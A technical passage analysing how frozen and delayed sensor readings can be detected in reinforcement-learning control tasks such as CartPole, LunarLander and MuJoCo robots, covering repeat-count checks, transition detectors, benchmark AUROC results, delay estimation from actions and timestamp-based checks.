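The fault stands out if the body should have moved by more than the network's usual error. In CartPole, this varies widely between sensors. In the simplified model used earlier, the agent has to push at every step, and each push changes the pole's angular velocity by about 16.8 degrees per second, so a frozen angular-velocity channel differs from the prediction at once. A frozen angle channel misses only 0.2 degrees of movement per step when the pole swings at 10 degrees per second.

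When the body is at rest, the expected movement is zero and so is the error. A lander standing on the pad or a walking robot holding a pose produces the same readings whether or not its sensors work, apart from any measurement noise. The fault is dormant during that time, which lengthens the measured time to alarm.

Some experimenters freeze a sensor at a value they choose. In *Enhancing Hardware Fault Tolerance in Machines with Reinforcement Learning Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024), the shoulder sensor of a simulated robot arm reports −1.5 radians whatever the joint's actual position. Freezing a sensor at a chosen value usually makes the reading jump when the fault starts, so a detector could respond to the jump and still miss a sensor that freezes at its last value.

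### What a live freeze does to the pole

The earlier CartPole policy pushes right when $\theta_t + 0.2\,\omega_t$ is positive. If the angle channel freezes while the pole is leaning 1 degree to the right and not swinging, the policy reads a lean of 1 degree at every later step and keeps correcting for it. In the simplified model, the pole moves through upright, drifts to the left and passes the 12-degree limit 89 steps after the freeze.

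In a logged injection, the policy would have balanced the pole throughout, and the true angle would have stayed close to the frozen reading. The live fault leaves more evidence because the other channels show the pole swinging mostly to the left while the angle reading stays the same.

If every channel freezes, a policy without random actions receives the same input at each step and returns the same action. If the pole starts upright and at rest, a constant push topples it in nine steps. The transition detector's inputs are also constant, so its error is the same at every step. Unless it averages over time, it raises the alarm on the first frozen transition or not at all. A test on logged data would behave differently, because the recorded actions would keep changing while the observations stayed the same.

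### Checking for exact repeats

A plain freeze has a much simpler signature than any of these scores. Count how many times in a row a channel has repeated its previous reading exactly:

$$c_{t,i} = \begin{cases} c_{t-1,i} + 1 & \text{if } y_{t,i} = y_{t-1,i}, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and raise an alarm when the count reaches a limit $K$. A simulator reports positions and velocities to many decimal places, so a moving body almost never produces the same number twice in a row. A limit of three or four would catch a frozen joint sensor within as many steps, with hardly any false alarms while the body moves. A dead channel that reads zero would trigger the same check.

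The limit has to differ between channels. LunarLander's leg flags repeat for hundreds of steps in a healthy episode, so the check is useless for them. Real sensors also round their readings. If an altimeter reports height in steps of 0.1 metres and the craft descends 0.02 metres per time step, each value appears about five times in a row, and $K$ has to be larger than that. The longest run of repeats in clean episodes is a reasonable starting point for $K$, but that run will be very long for a machine that often stands still.

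Adding random noise with a standard deviation of one millionth to the frozen value makes the check fail, because it removes every exact repeat, even though the reading is no more informative than before. This can happen on real hardware when the sensing part is stuck but the electronics still add noise, such as when ice traps the air in an airspeed sensor.

One can then compare the channel's recent variance with its normal variance. If movement normally contributes nine times as much variance as noise, a freeze cuts the total to a tenth, which is easy to notice. If the two contribute equally, a freeze only halves it. A variance estimated from 20 independent readings has a relative standard error of about 32%, so a halving in a single window could be chance. Small noise doesn't change the transition detector's signal, because the expected movement is still missing. A benchmark meant to measure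 what learned detectors add should therefore include frozen readings with added noise, and report the exact-repeat check as a baseline for frozen readings without it.

A second record of the readings can also reveal stale values. In *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, Gou and Lu (2026) corrupted data on its way from the simulator to the training program, using Pendulum, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Pusher. Some of their faults replaced an observation with zeros or with the value from the previous step. They point out that a stale reading would pass checks for out-of-range values and invalid numbers.

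Learning curves were a poor way to detect these faults. When the fault affected up to 10% of values, checking whether reward had risen by a minimum amount caught at most one faulty run in ten. On three tasks, Gou and Lu then recorded every step on both sides of the connection and compared the records. This comparison found all 585 faulty runs and identified the first wrong value in each. On Pendulum, it increased training time by a median of 3%.

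The comparison needs no model of normal behavior and works even when the body is at rest, provided the two recorded values differ. It detects only faults that arise between the two recording points, so it misses a frozen sensor, which puts the same value in both records.

### Results from robots, homes and industry

The Go2 experiments come closest to a learned-detector result for stuck sensors in MuJoCo. Ziegler and colleagues injected 37 faults, among them stuck readings, while the policy controlled the robot. Their method works from the effect that a reading should have on the legs:

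1. A simple model learns to imitate the policy's joint commands. It adds a regular gait pattern to corrections that it can attribute to individual sensors.
2. Healthy episodes provide the normal size of each joint's correction at 20 points of the stride.
3. A correction counts as abnormal when it is more than two standard deviations from normal.
4. The method blames the sensor that contributes most to the abnormal corrections.

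One method used recordings of faulty episodes and identified the right sensor for 27 of the 37 faults. A second method, which picked the sensor whose readings deviated most from their healthy values at the same point of the stride, was correct for only 8. A third method, which needs access to the policy's internals, was correct for 33.

In a separate test, the method had to decide during each episode whether there was a fault. It raised an alarm in 454 of 640 faulty episodes and in none of 64 healthy ones. A simpler detector that counted unusual readings never raised an alarm. This fits the argument that faulty readings can look plausible, but Ziegler and colleagues tested that detector at only one threshold, the highest value seen in healthy episodes.

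The paper gives no separate result for frozen sensors, so these numbers provide little evidence about them. The faults were present from the first step, so there was no healthy period, and 444 of the 454 alarms came at the earliest moment the method allowed, 5.48 seconds into the episode. The researchers also chose ten of the faults partly because the method had done well on them in early tests. And a lander lacks the reference that a robot's steady stride provides for every moment of its cycle.

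Work on other kinds of data is less closely related. Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, freeze up to half of the eligible channels in recordings from an air-quality station, a wind turbine, an electricity transformer and road sensors. At full severity, a frozen channel holds one value throughout the 96-hour history that the forecasting model receives. The benchmark measures how much the faults worsen the forecasts, and on the road data, stuck and missing readings caused most of the decline.

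It does not test detection, but a transition detector also makes forecasts, so a frozen input could spoil its predictions for healthy channels too. The size of this effect in a control task is uncertain because the recordings are hourly, while a HalfCheetah step lasts 0.05 seconds.

*Tureis* (Borhani, Andalibi and Asgari, 2026), a paper on smart homes, defines a stuck sensor as one that holds a fixed value for longer than expected, whether or not that value is in the normal range. Its detector hides one sensor at a time, reconstructs that sensor's readings from the other sensors, and compares them with the reported ones. After finding a faulty sensor, it ignores that sensor's data so that it can detect a second fault. On five public datasets, its score for locating a single faulty sensor, averaged over several fault types, was 7.6% higher than the best earlier method's.

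Predicting a sensor's reading from the other channels would suit a single frozen channel in MuJoCo. An ordinary transition detector starts from the frozen reading, so it registers only one step of missing movement. Reconstructing the reading from the other channels could reveal the whole gap since the freeze, for example 13 degrees when the CartPole pole falls. This requires the other channels to contain enough information, and they often do not. CartPole's physics is the same wherever the cart is on the track, so the other three readings at any one moment do not determine its position. If all the channels freeze together, the reconstruction matches the frozen readings and the method has nothing to compare them with.

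## Delayed readings

A delayed sensor reports correct measurements late. To simulate this, Mittag and colleagues replace every reading from the onset $t_0$ onwards with the whole observation from $k$ steps earlier:

$$y_t = x_{t-k} \quad (t \ge t_0), \qquad k = \lceil 10\,\sigma \rceil.$$

The brackets mean rounding up, so the severity $\sigma$ gives a delay of 1 to 10 steps, and severities of 0.41 and 0.5 both give a delay of five. The delay stays constant until the episode ends, whereas a frozen sensor falls one step further behind at every step. The fault affects only the log, so the policy still chose each recorded action from the current, correct reading.

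The same $k$ lasts very different times in different tasks:

| Task | One step | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.015 s | 0.15 s |
| CartPole | 0.02 s | 0.2 s |
| LunarLander | 0.02 s | 0.2 s |
| HalfCheetah | 0.05 s | 0.5 s |
| Ant | 0.05 s | 0.5 s |
| Acrobot | 0.2 s | 2 s |

The LunarLander figure comes from plangym, a library whose copy of the task's source code runs at 50 frames per second. The Acrobot figure comes from MTEnv, a library with its own version of that task. Breakout has no physical time scale. In the MuJoCo tasks, each agent step covers several steps of the physics engine, and according to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, users can change how many. Doing so changes how long a delay of $k$ steps lasts.

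### Why old readings look normal

Suppose a delay of three steps begins at step 10:

| Step | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | $x_7$ | $x_8$ | $x_9$ | $x_7$ | $x_8$ | $x_9$ | $x_{10}$ | $x_{11}$ |
| Recorded action | $a_7$ | $a_8$ | $a_9$ | $a_{10}$ | $a_{11}$ | $a_{12}$ | $a_{13}$ | $a_{14}$ |

Every reading is a real state from a clean episode, so a marginal detector finds nothing unusual. The readings also follow each other as they did in the clean episode, except for the jump back from $x_9$ to $x_7$ at the onset. A detector that uses only observations therefore has one abnormal transition to find.

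The actions give a detector more to work with. The machine moved from $x_7$ to $x_8$ under action $a_7$, but the log pairs that movement with $a_{10}$. For a transition detector with a perfect model $f$ of the physics, the prediction error after the jump is

$$y_{t+1} - f(y_t, a_t) = f(x_{t-k}, a_{t-k}) - f(x_{t-k}, a_t).$$

If the action's effect is linear, with a matrix $B$ that converts an action into a change of state, this simplifies to $B(a_{t-k} - a_t)$. The error depends on how much the action has changed over the last $k$ steps and how strongly actions affect the readings. It is zero whenever the current action equals the one from $k$ steps earlier, such as when a lander sits on the pad with its engines off.

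The table also shows a simple way to detect the benchmark's version of the fault, because the first $k$ readings after the onset are exact copies of the last $k$ before it. A program that stores the last ten observations could raise an alarm as soon as a moving body's whole observation matches a stored one.

This check works because the simulated onset is unrealistic. When the latency of a real link suddenly rises by three steps, the receiver already has $x_9$ and keeps it until $x_{10}$ arrives. The readings are then $x_9, x_9, x_9, x_9, x_{10}$, a short freeze instead of a jump back in time. An injector can reproduce this with

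$$y_t = x_{\max(t-k,\ t_0-1)}.$$

### The LunarLander results

The argument above limits the matched-time AUROC of marginal detectors. After the onset, such a detector gives the same scores as on the clean twin, but $k$ steps later. Over $n$ steps, the two lists of scores share all but $k$ values, so the AUROC cannot differ from 0.5 by more than $k/n$. On LunarLander, with about 334 steps after the onset and a delay of at most 10, the AUROC is within 0.03 of 0.5.

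In the six-task study, Mittag and colleagues tested delay on LunarLander and Breakout, with ten policies per task and five severity tiers. The table gives average matched-time AUROCs. The autoencoder is a marginal detector that compresses and reconstructs each observation, then uses the reconstruction error as its score.

| Detector | Uses the action | LunarLander | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | no | 0.504 | 0.482 |
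| Autoencoder | no | 0.507 | 0.482 |
| DEXTER | no | 0.508 | 0.639 |
| Simple window features | no | 0.514 | 0.515 |
| STI (ACTI without the action) | no | 0.517 | 0.662 |
| DEXTER+C | no | 0.570 | 0.720 |
| Ensemble disagreement | yes | 0.518 | 0.487 |
| ACTI | yes | about 0.68 | 0.680 |
| Single forward network | yes | 0.688 | 0.493 |
| PEDM | yes | 0.733 | 0.540 |

The LunarLander results fit the derivation well. Both marginal detectors are within the 0.03 limit. STI averages over 20 steps, so the jump at the onset can raise at most 20 of its 334 scores. That would bring its AUROC to about 0.53, and its actual AUROC was 0.517.

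Comparing ACTI with STI isolates the effect of including the action, which raised the AUROC by about 0.16 under delay and by an average of 0.010 over the four common faults. Ensemble disagreement also uses the action but never compares its predictions with the next reading, and its AUROC stayed near chance.

Even the best detector did only moderately well. The size of the gap between PEDM and the single forward network is uncertain because their 95% intervals overlap (0.700 to 0.775 and 0.646 to 0.744). Steps on which the current action is the same as the one $k$ steps earlier help explain the modest scores. If the two actions differ on a share $p$ of steps, a transition detector without memory can reach an AUROC of at most about $(1+p)/2$, so PEDM's 0.733 requires them to differ on at least about 47% of steps. Mittag and colleagues suggest that using the action might help more with policies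 whose actions are less predictable from the state.

In the July test on LunarLander, PEDM was again the best detector, with an AUROC of 0.697. Its false-positive rate at 95% detection was 0.846, compared with about 0.95 for a detector with no information. Its alarm came after 322.8 steps on average, counting each miss as 334 steps. Mittag and colleagues attribute PEDM's slow alarms to its strict threshold.

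The average also shows that the jump at the onset never triggered PEDM's alarm. Summed over 20 episodes, the alarms came 224 steps before the limit, but an immediate alarm in one episode alone would have contributed 334. The paper does not state which $k$ it used, so the jump may have been small. The window features raised the alarm sooner, after 72.6 steps on average, but with an AUROC of 0.533, many of those alarms were probably false.

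### A different order on Breakout

On Breakout, DEXTER+C performed best and PEDM was close to chance. STI did nearly as well as ACTI, so most of the evidence came from the observations. The derivation does not predict this for a long episode. The best detectors on Breakout all combine evidence over many steps, which suggests that they were responding to the jump at the onset.

That explanation requires short games. In a full game, with 667 steps after the onset, the jump could raise STI's AUROC by only 0.015. For the jump alone to raise it to 0.662, the games would have to end within about 60 steps of the onset. The marginal detectors' AUROCs of 0.482 also suggest that games ended early, because they are slightly below 0.485, the limit for full games at the longest delay. Mittag and colleagues do not report how long the games lasted, so the cause remains uncertain.

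### Why the MuJoCo tasks have no result for delay

Delay failed the severity qualification on Acrobot, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid because its measured effect fell as severity rose. The six-task study therefore has no MuJoCo result for delay.

Mittag and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but a repeating gait is a plausible cause. Suppose a joint angle follows a sine wave with an amplitude of 1 and a period of $P$ steps. The root-mean-square difference between the current angle and the one from $k$ steps earlier is

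$$\sqrt{2}\,\left|\sin\frac{\pi k}{P}\right|.$$

With a period of 12 steps, the difference grows until the delay reaches half a cycle and then shrinks:

| Delay $k$ | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 0.71 | 1.22 | 1.41 | 1.22 | 0.71 | 0 |

In a gait that repeats every 12 steps, a delay of 10 steps changes the readings no more than a delay of 2, because being 10 steps late looks the same as being 2 steps early. With a delay of 12 steps, the delayed readings match the current ones exactly, and because the actions repeat with the gait, the mismatch between readings and actions also disappears.

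The difference can peak before 10 steps only if the cycle is shorter than 20 steps. On HalfCheetah and Ant, 20 steps last one second, and an ordinary running stride can be shorter than that. On Humanoid, they last only 0.3 seconds, so the legs would have to complete more than three strides per second. This makes the explanation weaker for Humanoid, although some channels repeat faster than the legs do (the torso usually rises and falls twice per stride). Measuring the gait periods of the trained policies would test the explanation.

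Acrobot's arm also swings back and forth. With the link lengths, masses and inertias in the Acrobot code from Google (2020), small swings of the hanging arm have two natural periods, of about 11 and 17 steps. The difference between the delayed and current readings would start to shrink once the delay passes about half a period, or about 6 and 8 steps, although the larger swings the task requires take longer.

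According to the Farama Foundation, an Acrobot episode ends when the free end reaches the target height, and the reward threshold of −100 corresponds to about 100 steps. Yet the faults begin at about step 166 of 500. Mittag and colleagues do not explain what the log contains after a successful swing, so it is unclear what motion the delay test measured.

A lower maximum delay might have kept the fault in the study. In the sine-wave example, delays of 1 to 6 steps give six steadily increasing differences, and the qualification rule required only five distinct levels. An experimenter could measure the length of the gait cycles in clean episodes and limit the delay to half of the shortest one.

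### A delay that reaches the policy

With live delay, the policy also acts on the old readings. For the first $k$ steps after the onset, a deterministic policy receives the same readings as in the previous $k$ steps and repeats the same actions, so the mismatch that helped PEDM in the logged test is absent. During these steps, a transition detector can detect only the jump.

After those $k$ steps, the readings show how the machine responded to outdated actions. Successive readings no longer form normal pairs, because the clean policy would have chosen a different action in the state shown by the first reading. This could trigger even a detector that ignores the action. So a logged test may understate how well observation-only detectors would do on a live delay, and may let detectors that use the action respond too soon.

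In the simplified CartPole model from earlier, the policy keeps the pole balanced by alternating left and right pushes, and the pole rocks by less than 0.1 degrees either way. Suppose the readings then become delayed by five steps (0.1 seconds). Because five is odd, the first delayed reading makes the policy push in the opposite direction from the one it would choose with the current reading.

| Steps after onset | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
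|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True angle | −0.1 | 1.4 | 0.8 | −7.4 | −12.1 |
| Reading | 0.1 | −0.1 | 1.4 | 0.8 | −7.4 |

The pole passes the 12-degree limit after 20 steps, when the delayed reading is only 7.4 degrees. The first transition inconsistent with the policy's normal behaviour appears at step 6, so a detector that misses the jump has 14 steps in which to raise a useful alarm.

In a logged test of the same episode, the pole would stay up, and the result would depend on whether the delay was odd or even. With a delay of five, every recorded push would conflict with the change in velocity beside it. With a delay of four, every push would match the change in velocity, so no detector could find the fault after the jump.

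### Delay on some channels only

The benchmark delays the whole observation, but a machine's sensors may use separate connections, and only one of these may slow down. A partial delay should be easier to detect because the late readings are inconsistent with the others.

If only the cart's velocity reading $v$ is $k$ steps late in CartPole, the position residual from earlier becomes, with $p$ for the position and $\tau$ for the step length,

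$$r_t = p_{t+1} - p_t - \tau v_{t-k} = \tau\,(v_t - v_{t-k}).$$

It is nonzero whenever the velocity has changed over the last $k$ steps. HalfCheetah allows the same kind of check for each joint, since the Farama Foundation lists joint angles and angular velocities as separate channels.

A marginal detector may not respond even when channels disagree. Suppose a joint swings as a sine wave, so that its angle and angular velocity, each scaled to a variance of 1, trace a circle. Every clean pair has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 2. If the velocity arrives a quarter of a cycle late, the two readings are equal at every step, and the pairs trace a straight line through the centre. The squared distance then varies between 0 and 4 and is above 2 half the time, so the AUROC is 0.5, even though a working joint could not produce nearly all of these pairs. Kernel density estimation could do better,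 since it can give a high score to readings in the empty middle of the circle.

### Estimating the delay from the actions

The derivation suggests a way to measure the delay as well as detect it. The movement from $x_{t-k}$ to $x_{t-k+1}$ fits the action from $k$ steps earlier, so a program can try several delays and choose the one that makes the readings easiest to predict. With a forward network $\hat f$ trained on clean episodes, the estimate over the last $m$ transitions is

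$$\hat d = \arg\min_{0 \le d \le 10}\ \sum_{j=t-m+1}^{t} \bigl\lVert y_{j+1} - \hat f(y_j, a_{j-d}) \bigr\rVert^2.$$

An estimate that stays above zero would trigger the alarm. The method needs no extra training, but neither study by Mittag and colleagues tests it. They measured a median of 0.64 microseconds for one forward network, so trying 11 delays would take about 7 microseconds per transition, far less than PEDM needs.

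In CartPole, the calculation matches the logged pushes against those inferred from the readings, because each change in the pole's angular velocity reveals which push the cart received. If the log lists right, left, left, right and the same sequence appears in the readings two steps later, the delay is two steps. If the pushes were as random as coin tosses, there would be about a 1% chance that any of the ten wrong delays would match ten pushes in a row.

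The delay estimate is ambiguous when actions follow a regular pattern. If left and right pushes alternate, delays of 0, 2 and 4 steps fit equally well, and if a gait repeats every 12 steps, a 12-step delay looks the same as no delay. If the actions are constant, every delay fits equally well. Small random changes to the actions would distinguish these delays but would also disturb the machine slightly.

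The estimate cannot distinguish a late sensor from a slow actuator either. If the readings are current but the motors carry out each command $k$ steps late, the machine moves from $x_t$ to $f(x_t, a_{t-k})$, and the prediction error with a linear action effect is again $B(a_{t-k} - a_t)$. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) notes that the delays in observing the state, choosing an action and carrying it out add up, and that only their total matters for the agent's decisions. Repairing the machine still requires knowing which part is slow.

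### Acting on late readings

If the delay is known, the control system can partly correct for it. It can estimate the current state by starting from the old reading $x_{t-k}$ and simulating the last $k$ actions with a model of the physics. A policy trained without delay can then act on the estimate. Errors in the model accumulate over the $k$ predictions, so the correction gets worse as the delay grows.

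Several recent studies instead train the agent to handle delay. *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) describes the standard approach, which gives the agent the old state and all the actions taken since. For a fixed delay, the input then again contains everything relevant to predicting what comes next, which standard algorithms rely on. However, the input space becomes much larger. With LunarLander's four actions and a delay of ten steps, each old state can come with $4^{10}$ action sequences, or just over a million.

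An agent can learn to handle delay from recordings made without it. *Belief-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning for Delay-Robust Policy Optimization* (2025) builds these combined inputs from such recordings, which could also provide artificially delayed examples for training a delay estimator. But a policy that takes only the eight current LunarLander channels cannot use the extra inputs, so the policy has to be trained with them before the sensor fails.

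Real delays also vary. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025) notes that a delay may not last a whole number of steps, that the agent may not know its length, and that one long delay often follows another when a network or processor is congested. An injector that draws each step's delay independently would not reproduce these runs of long delays.

A varying delay disrupts readings in more ways than a constant one. When the delay grows by one step, the receiver has no new reading and repeats the last one. When it shrinks by one step, the receiver skips a reading, and the body appears to move two steps at once. Readings may also arrive out of order. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* keeps them in order by using each reading only after all earlier ones have arrived and been used, but one very late reading then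 holds up all those behind it.

### Timestamps

Engineers can avoid most of this inference by having the sensor timestamp each reading. The receiver subtracts the timestamp from the current time to get the reading's age, and raises an alarm when the age exceeds a limit. Unlike the learned detectors, this check works when the body is at rest or repeats the same motion, and it gives the length of the delay. It can also identify which channel is late if each sensor timestamps its own readings.

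The check requires the sensor and receiver to have synchronised clocks. Humanoid's steps last 15 milliseconds, so a clock error of 20 milliseconds could hide a delay of one step or make a current reading look more than a step old. If the sensor sends one reading per step, a running count can replace the clock. The receiver compares the number on the latest message with the number it should have received by then. Checking only that the numbers are consecutive would miss a constant delay, which leaves them consecutive.

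The timestamp must also record when the measurement was taken. If the receiving software stamps each message on arrival, a reading that spent half a second in a queue appears new, as do the repeated camera positions in PX4's simulated fault. Comparing readings with actions does not rely on the timestamp, so it could still reveal such a delay while the machine is moving irregularly.

The observations in these benchmarks have no timestamps, so the tests are relevant to machines whose timestamps are missing or wrong. An experimenter could add a measurement time to each simulated reading and report the age check as a baseline. Repeating the test with timestamps added on arrival would show how much a learned detector helps when the age check fails.
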